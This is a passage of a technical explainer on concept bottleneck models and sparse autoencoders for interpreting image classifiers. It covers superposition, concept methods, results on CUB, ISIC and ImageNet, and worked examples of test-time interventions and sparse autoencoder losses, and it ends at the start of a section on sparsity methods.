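# Concept Bottleneck Models and Sparse Autoencoders for Explaining Image Classifiers Across Datasets

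## Classifiers, concepts and the three kinds of image dataset

Concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders are two methods for describing, in terms a person can understand, what an image classifier relies on to assign an image to a class. In this field, a concept is any property of an image that a person can recognise and name, such as a colour, part, texture or object. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies images through a layer of named concepts, such as "striped belly" or "hooked beak". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that finds recurring patterns inside an already trained classifier, which somebody then has to name. Researchers have tried both methods on images of birds, medical images and everyday photographs, and have also combined them since 2024.

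### From pixels to a class

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers as input. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and, in many designs, replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies most of its labelled examples correctly.

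Near the end, the network has boiled the picture down to a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. This vector is the activation, and the same word serves for a single entry of it. The part of the network that produces it is the backbone. One last layer turns the activation $a$ into a score for each class $r$,

$$\text{score}_r = w_r \cdot a + b_r,$$

where $w_r$ holds the weights for that class and $b_r$ is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Whatever the last layer uses about the picture must therefore be somewhere in $a$, and explaining the decision is largely a matter of reading $a$.

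The obvious way to interpret an image classifier is one unit at a time, and this sometimes works. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied Google's image classifier InceptionV1 and found families of units that respond to curves, with each unit responding to a particular orientation. They supported this interpretation with seven kinds of evidence, including tests on synthetic curves and a set of hand-written weights that closely mimicked the originals. But another unit in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle property that all three share. A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Polysemantic units also make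 the connections between layers harder to interpret, because a link between two units with five meanings each combines 25 possible connections that can't be examined separately.

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the assumption that each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum

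$$a = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the picture and $W_i$ is its direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can exploit this slack at a price: when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. If most features are absent from most pictures, such collisions are rare and the price is low.

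"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

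Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes superposition to architectures that do not constrain how a network packs its activations, so it is not inevitable. What Elhage and colleagues call "features" also differ from concepts. They used the word for any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, and deliberately allowed for properties that people do not understand. A method could therefore recover a genuine feature that nobody can name.

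### Heat maps and concepts

For years the usual explanation of an image classifier was a heat map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its influence on the class score. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the viewer cannot tell whether the wing's colour, bars or shape mattered. A concept explanation is meant to identify which of these did.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how much people learn from heat maps. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, sometimes with the wrong word, and trained networks on the captioned pictures. They then removed the captions to check whether each network had relied on the picture or the text. Finally, they showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. The workers answered correctly 52% of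 the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test was small, with only three classes and two heat-map methods.

Their alternative, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets a user define a concept by example. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the "striped" direction. TCAV then shifts the activation of each zebra picture slightly along that direction and reports the fraction of pictures for which the zebra score rises. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and discard concepts for which this fraction does not differ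 reliably from one half.

On a network that grades diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a fairly high score for the mild grade to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This was consistent with the network's errors, as it often mistook mild cases for moderate ones.

### A short history

TCAV needs a person to propose each concept. The slightly earlier *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), automated the search with a fixed list of more than a thousand concepts, from colours to whole scenes. They assembled images labelled with these concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and measured how well those regions overlapped with each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeded 0.04, a lenient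 threshold.

Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix together the 256 units in a layer. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer and, with a matching correction in the next layer, every prediction, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual units are thus much easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, and a network's accuracy doesn't indicate how interpretable it is. The method's weakness is that it only tests for concepts on its list, so a unit that tracks something else gets a low score or a wrong name. One InceptionV1 unit matched "cat" best but, according to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

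In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict a given list of concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone, instead of searching a finished network for concepts. The idea dates back at least to 2009, when it was used to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks had since become more accurate than those early versions. Koh and colleagues showed that a modern version could roughly match the accuracy of ordinary networks if the training data included concept labels.

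Sparse autoencoders came from research on language models. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the toy experiments on superposition prompted researchers to try to undo it by rebuilding each activation from a few entries in a much larger dictionary of directions. This worked on language models in 2023, and others began applying it to vision networks in 2024. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained classifier, then build a concept bottleneck model from those concepts.

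Much of this work uses two general-purpose vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space, so a program can measure how well "a bird with a red belly" fits a photograph without any bird-specific training. This makes CLIP a convenient source of concept names and scores, though they are less reliable for phrases it represents poorly. DINOv2 learned from images without labels or captions. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters and distilled it into smaller ones whose activations can be used for many tasks without further training. DINOv2 cannot supply concept names, but its activations are good for measuring whether two image regions look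 alike. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether a concept picks out similar-looking evidence across images.

### Birds, skin lesions and everyday objects

What counts as a good concept depends on the images. Fine-grained datasets contain many similar classes, specialised ones contain images that only experts can interpret, and general-purpose ones cover a wide range of ordinary things.

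The standard fine-grained example is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Useful concepts here are small visible differences, such as the colour of the belly or the shape of the beak. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took 312 such attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and paid online workers to mark them on every image, along with the positions of 15 body parts. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) points out that most people can judge the length of a beak or the colour of a wing even if they could not name the species. Some sparrow species look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers.

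CUB's attribute labels are the closest thing the field has to ground truth for concepts, but they contain errors. A single worker without birding expertise supplied each label, and workers disagreed about whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues (2020) therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They also dropped attributes that fewer than ten species shared, which left 112. Most later work on CBMs uses this scheme or a similar one. The resulting labels describe the species and may not match the photograph. A bird whose belly is behind a branch still has the label "white belly", and a female gets the male's plumage labels if males are in the majority. Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of knee X-rays, does not have this problem. Radiologists graded each image separately, so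 two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes. Caltech warns on CUB's official page that some of the dataset's pictures also occur in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on part of the CUB test set.

The main example for specialised images is ISIC 2018, a public challenge on photographs of skin lesions taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Its classification task has 10,015 training images in seven diagnostic classes, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) collected the images in Vienna and Queensland and describe them in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis for more than half of the lesions. The classes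 are very uneven in size. *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles* reports 6,705 images of moles but only 115 of dermatofibromas, a benign growth. A method that learns concepts from the images therefore has few examples of the rare classes to learn from.

A useful concept here is a clinical sign, such as the central white patch with a surrounding net of lines that is typical of a dermatofibroma. Identifying such a sign takes a dermatologist, and even dermatologists often disagree. The challenge supplied no concept labels for the classification images, but a separate task included 2,594 training images with outlines marking five such attributes. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) report in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* that the best entry reached an average overlap of only 0.473 with those outlines,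 compared with about 0.84 for the best entries in the easier task of outlining whole lesions. They suggest that one likely reason is that experts agree poorly on the attributes. If so, a low score against these labels is weak evidence that a concept is wrong.

ImageNet, the usual general-purpose dataset, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household appliances. Almost anyone could name the relevant concepts. In the model of De Santis and colleagues, for instance, indicator lights help to identify a modem rather than a radio, while control knobs suggest a radio. The difficulty is that ImageNet needs so many concepts. A pineapple may be peeled on a plate or growing in a field, and each setting needs its own concepts. De Santis and colleagues used 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, against 278 for CUB and 73 for ISIC 2018. ImageNet labels only the class of each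 image, so researchers have to borrow concept labels from elsewhere or have another model produce them.

COCO (Common Objects in Context) partly fills that gap. It contains images of everyday scenes, usually with several objects in each, and annotators outlined the objects of 80 common kinds. These object labels can be used as concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent work that checks sparse autoencoders against the annotations of both CUB and COCO. "Bicycle" and "dog" are easy concepts to verify, but they are whole objects, and a method that works for them may not work for parts such as spokes or floppy ears.

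### Three questions for the evidence

The model of De Santis and colleagues misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, chiefly because it gave a high score to the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that score to zero, the model predicted the correct diagnosis. A concept explanation has to identify the concepts that a prediction depends on in this way.

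The first question is whether a method can recover concepts from such images at all, which here means finding a signal that recurs across lesions and that somebody could describe. The second is whether the recovered concepts match their names. A language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the phrase about nests after looking at example images, and the signal might instead follow a colour cast or something else that tends to accompany nests. The third is whether the classifier uses the concepts. Zeroing the score settles this for the bottleneck model, at least for that one image, but not for the original network from which the concept came.

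The question about names is the hardest to answer. De Santis and colleagues concede that the field has no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation. Alshami and colleagues find models that predict both concepts and classes well while using the wrong parts of the image, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers can at least compare concepts with human labels on CUB and COCO. They can do this for five disputed attributes on ISIC 2018, and on ImageNet only after someone adds concept labels.

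## How a concept bottleneck model works

### From image to concepts to class

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. A network $g$ turns the image $x$ into one score per concept, and a simpler classifier $f$ turns those scores into a class. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so the image can affect the class only through the concept scores.

Koh and colleagues turned ordinary classifiers into concept bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit towards the label of its concept. The model needs concept labels only during training, and afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

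In symbols, the backbone produces an activation $a$, and the concept layer computes a raw score (a logit) $\ell_j = v_j \cdot a + d_j$ for each concept $j$. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-\ell_j})$, squeezes the logit into a probability $c_j$ between 0 and 1. The class score then has the same form as in any classifier, with concepts in place of the activation:

$$\text{score}_r = \sum_j w_{rj}\, c_j + b_r.$$

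The product $w_{rj} c_j$ is the contribution of concept $j$ to class $r$, and the explanation lists the largest contributions. This requires a linear $f$, which Koh and colleagues used for birds. For knee X-rays they used a small three-layer network, in which a concept has no single weight.

Here is an invented example with two similar birds. The yellow warbler and Wilson's warbler are both yellow underneath, but the male Wilson's warbler has a black cap. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a yellow warbler these four scores:

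| Concept | Score | Weight for yellow warbler | Weight for Wilson's warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| black crown | 0.8 | −2 | 3 |
| yellow crown | 0.3 | 2 | −1 |
| striped breast | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |

With both constants $b_r$ at zero, the yellow warbler scores $0.9 - 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.7$ and Wilson's warbler scores $0.9 + 2.4 - 0.3 - 0.4 = 2.6$. A softmax converts these scores to probabilities, giving Wilson's warbler 87%. Its score comes mostly from the black crown, which contributes 2.4 points. A user who sees that the "black crown" is only the shadow of a leaf can set that concept's score to 0. The totals then become 2.3 for the yellow warbler and 0.2 for Wilson's warbler, and the model gives the yellow warbler 89%.

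A correction of this kind is called a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining, and it shows how the model's decision would change if a concept's score were different. The intervention changes only a number inside the model, and the concept need not cause the class. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but if the two tend to occur together, correcting the model's swelling score can still improve the arthritis grade it predicts.

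### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict the class from the *true* concept labels. In sequential training, $g$ learns in the same way, but $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

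$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises errors about the class $y_i$ of image $i$, $L_C$ penalises errors about its concept labels $c_{ij}$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero the model turns into an ordinary classifier, and as it grows very large the result approaches sequential training.

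They tested the schemes on CUB, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, so they measured its error as the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the predicted and correct grades.

| Training | Wrong species (birds) | Wrong concepts (birds) | Error in grade (knees) |
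|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | n/a | 0.441 |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird concepts out of the ordinary network afterwards with a linear classifier, which got 9.3% of them wrong. So training on concepts from the start helps when the relevant ones are known in advance and labels exist.

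The bottleneck also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scenery for training, then reshuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Because species share concepts, "black wings" appears against many kinds of scenery during training, so the model is less likely to associate it with one of them. Both error rates are still high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

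### What the first intervention experiments showed

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did slightly worse than the other schemes before any correction but did best once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its $f$ was trained only on true concept values.

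An accurate model can still respond badly to corrections. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ too low on the knee data, replacing predicted concept values with true ones made the joint model's grades slightly worse, because the units had drifted away from the concepts they were named after. Corrections also helped less when $f$ was linear, even though accuracy beforehand was similar. This smaller benefit is awkward because a linear $f$ is the one people can read, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

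Correcting concepts was more complicated for birds because the sequential and joint models fed logits to $f$, and a logit has no natural value for "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for a concept that was present and the 5th percentile for one that was absent. They corrected related concepts together, because someone who sees a red wing also knows that it isn't black, and they skipped body parts that the photograph did not show. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts, picked in random order.

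*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) calls its bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species are given the same concept values. I would give the second reason more weight than the paper does, because with species-wide labels, each correction also rules out some species, whatever the individual bird looks like.

### Hard and soft concepts

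A soft bottleneck passes real numbers to $f$, either probabilities or logits. A hard one passes only 0 or 1. In the warbler example, rounding the scores leaves only the yellow belly and black crown at 1, so Wilson's warbler scores 4 and the other species scores −1. After the user removes the black crown, both species score 1. The small scores for a yellow crown and a striped breast would have broken the tie, but rounding set them to 0.

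Soft scores keep such information, and according to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), they can raise accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. But they can also carry information about the class that is unrelated to the named concept, a problem known as leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed hard concepts as a remedy in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They attributed the accuracy gap between hard and soft models to an insufficient set of concepts and an inexpressive concept predictor.

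The accuracy lost by using hard concepts varies. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained hard and soft models with the same backbone and found almost no difference in accuracy on CUB (67.3% for hard, 67.5% for soft). On CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 everyday classes, the hard model was 1.3 percentage points less accurate. Alshami and colleagues report that hard models often lose accuracy and are difficult to optimise, but that soft models leak more.

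Concept embedding models give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace the single score with two learned vectors, $e_j^+$ for "present" and $e_j^-$ for "absent". The model also predicts a probability $p_j$ that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

$$e_j = p_j\, e_j^+ + (1 - p_j)\, e_j^-.$$

If the model estimates $p_j = 0.1$ for a concept that is present, the user sets $p_j$ to 1 and $f$ receives only $e_j^+$. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for such corrections by making them at random during training. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) also trains the model together with a policy for choosing which concept to ask about.

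The vectors are meant to keep accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections worked better with them than in standard CBMs. Park's more recent results are less favourable. On CUB, the embedding model started slightly ahead of the hard CBM, at 69.6%, but averaged only 87.5% over a whole sequence of corrections, compared with 96.0% for the hard CBM. This may be partly because the vectors depend on the image, so even a corrected concept carries more information than a yes or no.

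### Letting one correction change other concepts

In the warbler example, the "yellow crown" score stayed at 0.3 after the user ruled out a black crown. A birdwatcher would have raised it. Raising it to 0.9 would have increased the yellow warbler's probability from 89% to 98%. A standard CBM cannot update one concept's score when a user corrects another, because it treats the concepts as independent given the image.

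Autoregressive CBMs, also from Havasi and colleagues, predict the concepts one at a time, each from the image and the concepts before it. Correcting a concept therefore directly affects only the concepts after it, and updating the earlier ones takes repeated sampling. Training and prediction also slow down as the number of concepts grows.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead predict a joint normal distribution over all the logits, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records which concepts go together. When a user corrects a set $S$ of concepts, their logits move to new values $\eta'_S$, and the expected logits of the rest shift to

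$$\mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} \left(\eta'_S - \mu_S\right).$$

Concepts that co-vary more with the corrected ones move further. The user supplies only a yes or no, so the method has to choose the corrected concepts' new values, $\eta'_S$, by searching a region of plausible values for those that best fit the correction. Park objects that the other concepts then depend on these chosen values instead of the correction itself. On both CIFAR datasets, the first few corrections made the stochastic model less accurate.

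Park's own model learns a set of typical concept profiles. One of them covers Brewer's blackbirds, American crows and groove-billed anis, which belong to different families but are all uniformly black. For each image, the model assigns a probability to every profile. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates these probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each profile's probability by the probability of the true value under that profile, rescales the results, and recomputes the remaining concepts. After five corrections on CUB, Park's model classified 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic CBM and 76.8% for the hard one. CUB suits this approach because its species-wide labels make the concepts unusually predictable from one another. On CIFAR-10, where the labels come from CLIP, the average advantage over the stochastic model was only 1.5 points.

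### Post-hoc CBMs: concepts from other images or from text

All of these models need concept labels for the training images, and few datasets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave an already trained backbone frozen and take the concepts from elsewhere:

1. For each concept, find a direction $v_j$ as in TCAV, from pictures with and without the concept. The pictures can come from any labelled dataset, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs.
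2. For each image in the actual task, compute the concept score $a \cdot v_j / \lVert v_j \rVert^2$, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction.
3. Train a linear classifier from these scores to the classes, with a penalty that drives many of the weights to zero.

If the backbone is CLIP, text can replace the pictures in the first step, and CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" serves as the concept's direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, by looking up relations for each class, such as what it has, what it is made of and what it is part of.

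An optional last step adds a second classifier that works on the raw activation to make up for what the concepts miss. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original network's 70.1%. But much of the decision may then bypass the concepts, and the explanation doesn't cover that part.

Learning a concept vector from another dataset's images assumes that the concept looks much the same in those images as in the task's. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that a concept can keep its meaning across datasets while its activations shift, so that the vector learned on the first dataset no longer fits. A "striped" vector learned from fabrics might do poorly on a sparrow's breast.

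For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight clinical signs from another set of dermatoscope images, a very close match for the task. They measured how often the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On HAM10000, the bottleneck model did so 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network. On a second collection of lesions, the bottleneck model scored 73.6% and the original network 82.1%. They describe both results as matching the original network, which seems generous for the second.

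The text route assumes that CLIP has learned the concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider it reliable for "red" or "thorns" but less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

### Label-free CBMs: concepts from a language model

ConceptNet fails on specialised class names. It has nothing useful on the groove-billed ani, and a CUB model built from its concepts reached an accuracy of 2%. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 instead. Their method also works with backbones other than CLIP:

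1. For each class, ask GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Delete phrases that are longer than 30 characters, too close to a class name, or near-duplicates of other phrases. Also delete phrases to which CLIP responds only weakly on the training images.
3. Use CLIP to score every remaining phrase against every training image.
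4. Train a linear layer on the frozen backbone so that each unit's pattern of scores across the images resembles CLIP's pattern for one phrase. Delete the phrases for which this fails on held-out images.
5. Train a final layer with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

For step 4, let $q$ be a unit's scores on all the images and $p$ be CLIP's scores for the phrase, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

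$$\frac{q^3 \cdot p^3}{\lVert q^3 \rVert\, \lVert p^3 \rVert},$$

where the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing makes the images with extreme scores count most. A unit therefore has to agree with CLIP mainly on the pictures that show the concept most clearly.

This was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Interventions still work, as when one ImageNet model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet (a kind of hat) because of a high score for "a hat", and setting that score to zero corrected the prediction.

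On CUB, the label-free model and the post-hoc CBM each lost about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unmodified network. The label-free model fell from 76.7% to 74.3% in the paper by Oikarinen and colleagues, and the post-hoc CBM fell from 61.2% to just under 60% in the paper by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The starting accuracies differ although both papers cite the same public source for the network. I therefore don't think the comparison supports Oikarinen and colleagues' conclusion that the label-free model clearly beats the post-hoc CBM.

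### Why the lists contain things that nobody can see

GPT-3 receives only the name of a class, not its images, so it lists what people write about the class, including sounds, purposes and places. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" and "location" among the label-free concepts. The published model for Places365, a dataset of scenes, has weights for "good acoustics" and "a menu with inexpensive items".

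Other phrases describe visible things that the dataset's photographs don't show. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, GPT-3's suggestions included "a bed" and "a coffee mug".

The filters remove some of these concepts, including the bed and the mug. But they rely on CLIP's similarity scores, and CLIP gives a score to any phrase, whether or not the thing it names is in the picture. "Loud music" probably scores fairly high on photographs of concerts. The filters also remove some concepts that are present. For CIFAR-10, they deleted "legs" as absent, although the dataset has many images of horses, deer and dogs.

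The concept lists also change from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points, but the explanations for the same images could use quite different concepts and weights. This makes it hard to treat any one list as the definitive set of concepts behind a decision.

Oikarinen and colleagues expect their method to work best where CLIP does. For medical images that come with concept labels, they recommend a method that uses those labels.

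### VLG-CBM: concepts that a detector can point to

Srivastava and colleagues keep the language model's list but replace CLIP's scores with the output of an object detector, Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase and draws boxes around whatever matches it:

1. Ask a language model for the visual features of each class.
2. Give the detector each training image together with the phrases for that image's class, and keep the boxes above a confidence threshold.
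3. Delete every phrase that never gets a box. This removes many of the non-visual ones.
4. Label a concept as present in an image if it has a box there, and as absent otherwise.
5. Train the concept layer on these yes-or-no labels. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled with that concept only.
6. Train a final layer with, in the strictest setting, an average of five non-zero weights per class.

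With five weights per class, VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet, while label-free CBMs reached 53.5% and 60.3%. The limit matters because explanations usually list only the top few concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in an ordinary label-free model for CUB, 49% of its predictions changed, so a top-five list would have left out much of what determined the original predictions.

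In step 2, the detector looks only for phrases that the language model listed for the image's own class. If "a red head" is on the list for one woodpecker species but not for another, every picture of the second species is labeled "absent" for that phrase, even if the bird's head is red. As a side effect, the labels partly depend on the class, much as they do after the majority vote in CUB.

The method assumes that the detector can find the concept in this kind of image. That is reasonable for a beak or a steering wheel, but much less so for a faint net of pigment in a skin lesion. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on large pretrained models, and expect it to improve as those models do. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that the kind of labelling error matters as well as the number. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many images, but a labeller that always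 reports "clouds" along with "sky" trains the concept layer to confuse the two.

Builders of post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBMs all start with a list of concepts and look for them in a backbone trained for another purpose. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) question this starting point because nobody knows in advance which concepts a trained network encodes. They instead extract recurring directions from the activations first, then work out what those directions mean.

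## How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts in a vision model

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a vision model's activation space without labels or a list of concepts. It learns to reconstruct the activations that a frozen backbone produces for a large set of images, using only a small number of directions for each activation. A direction that helps reconstruct the activations of many images probably represents something those images share.

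### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation $a$ with $n$ entries into $m$ latents,

$$z = \sigma\big(W(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{a} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of latent $k$ and $d_k$ is its direction, a vector of length 1. The $m$ directions make up the dictionary. Each row of $W$ holds the encoder's weights for one latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how easily each latent switches on. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a typical activation, often the median, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The function $\sigma$ sets many of the latents to zero. In the oldest design it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

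A sparse autoencoder usually has far more latents than the activation has entries. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) used between 6,144 and 24,576 latents for CLIP activations with 768 entries.

Training minimises the loss

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z) + \alpha L_{\text{aux}},$$

averaged over the training activations. The squared distance measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. $R(z)$ is a penalty for using too many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The classic choice is the L1 penalty, which is simply the sum of the latents, since none of them is negative. $L_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, is an optional term that trains unused latents to rebuild whatever the others missed.

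Suppose an activation has only two entries, $a = (1.2, 1.6)$, the dictionary has the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$. Two latents can rebuild the activation exactly, as $1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$, and so can one, as $2\,d_3$. The L1 penalty is 2.8 for the pair and 2.0 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent.

Whether that description is better depends on what the directions represent. If $d_1$ is "yellow" and $d_2$ is "striped", $d_3$ might be a separate concept, such as "wasp", or just the combination of yellow and striped, and the loss is the same in both cases.

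### The linear representation hypothesis

The case for SAEs depends on the linear representation hypothesis. The version Chiaburu and colleagues use adds to the account of superposition the claim that each of the nearly perpendicular directions matches a concept people can understand. If so, a good dictionary should approximate that set of directions.

The hypothesis implies three conditions on the dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has entries ($m \gg n$), the overlap $|d_k \cdot d_l|$ between any two directions stays below some small $\delta$, and each activation uses at most $K$ latents, with $K$ much smaller than $m$. SAE designers commonly optimise for these conditions, but Chiaburu and colleagues argue that they are at most necessary, not sufficient. None of the conditions requires that people understand the directions, so an SAE can satisfy all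 three with directions that nobody would recognise as concepts.

The loss can even be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment with points from two round clouds in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features to find. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. The survey also cites SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

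Some concepts may span more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A vision model could plausibly represent which way an animal faces on a circle too. An SAE needs many latents to cover such a circle, each responding to part of it, much as each curve unit in InceptionV1 responds to one orientation.

### Ways to force sparsity

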